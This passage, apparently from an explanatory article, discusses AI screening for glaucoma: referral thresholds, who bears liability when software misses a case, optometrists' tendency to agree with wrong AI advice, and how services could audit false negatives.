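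India has professional guidance on screening for diabetic eye disease that covers referral, training and the role of AI. Udenia and colleagues call for equivalent guidance on glaucoma, including what a service should do after a positive, negative or unusable result. They also warn against applying a specialist hospital's referral threshold in the community. The fixed threshold used in Lisbon prevented the researchers from fitting the software to their own results, but the best threshold may be different for another population or another definition of glaucoma.

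### Who answers for a missed case

Companies and researchers developing these tools say the clinician remains in charge. Giles Edmonds, clinical services director at Specsavers, says in *AI in optometry* that responsibility and judgement "always sit with the clinician". In the Specsavers announcement, Horler calls the optometrist "the primary decision-maker". Catherine Jan, who led the Australian trial, says only an eye care provider can make the diagnosis.

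These statements describe how the companies and researchers want people to use the tools, but legal liability depends on the country's law, the contracts between the parties and what went wrong. For example, an optometrist may have ignored a correct warning, a company may have overstated its software's accuracy, or a practice may have failed to send a referral.

The principle is easiest to apply when an optometrist examines the patient and the AI gives a second opinion. Even then, making the optometrist formally responsible does little to protect against the software's mistakes. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, between 77% and 92% of optometrists agreed with the wrong recommendation, depending on how the AI presented it. A company that holds optometrists responsible for such errors should at least tell them which kinds of eye its software tends to get wrong, and give them enough time to reach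 their own judgement.

In automated screening, there may be no clinician to hold responsible for a negative result. Under the Lisbon rule, a person with a low risk score and normal eye pressure goes home, and no doctor has to look at the photograph. In the Australian clinics, a general practitioner receives the report but may not have the training to check it against the image. If the software misses a case in either service, the organisation running the service is arguably more responsible than the person who took the photograph, because it chose the software, the threshold and the arrangements for repeat screening.

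Such an organisation would have to look for missed cases, because a patient with a false negative has no reason to complain until they notice sight loss, possibly years later. Udenia and colleagues suggest that specialists regularly examine a sample of people with negative results, and that services track how many images are unusable and retest the software whenever the camera or software version changes. Services could also keep the photograph, risk score, software version and clinician's decision together in the patient's record. An investigator could then tell whether the AI missed the disease, the clinician overruled a correct warning, or the patient never received an appointment.
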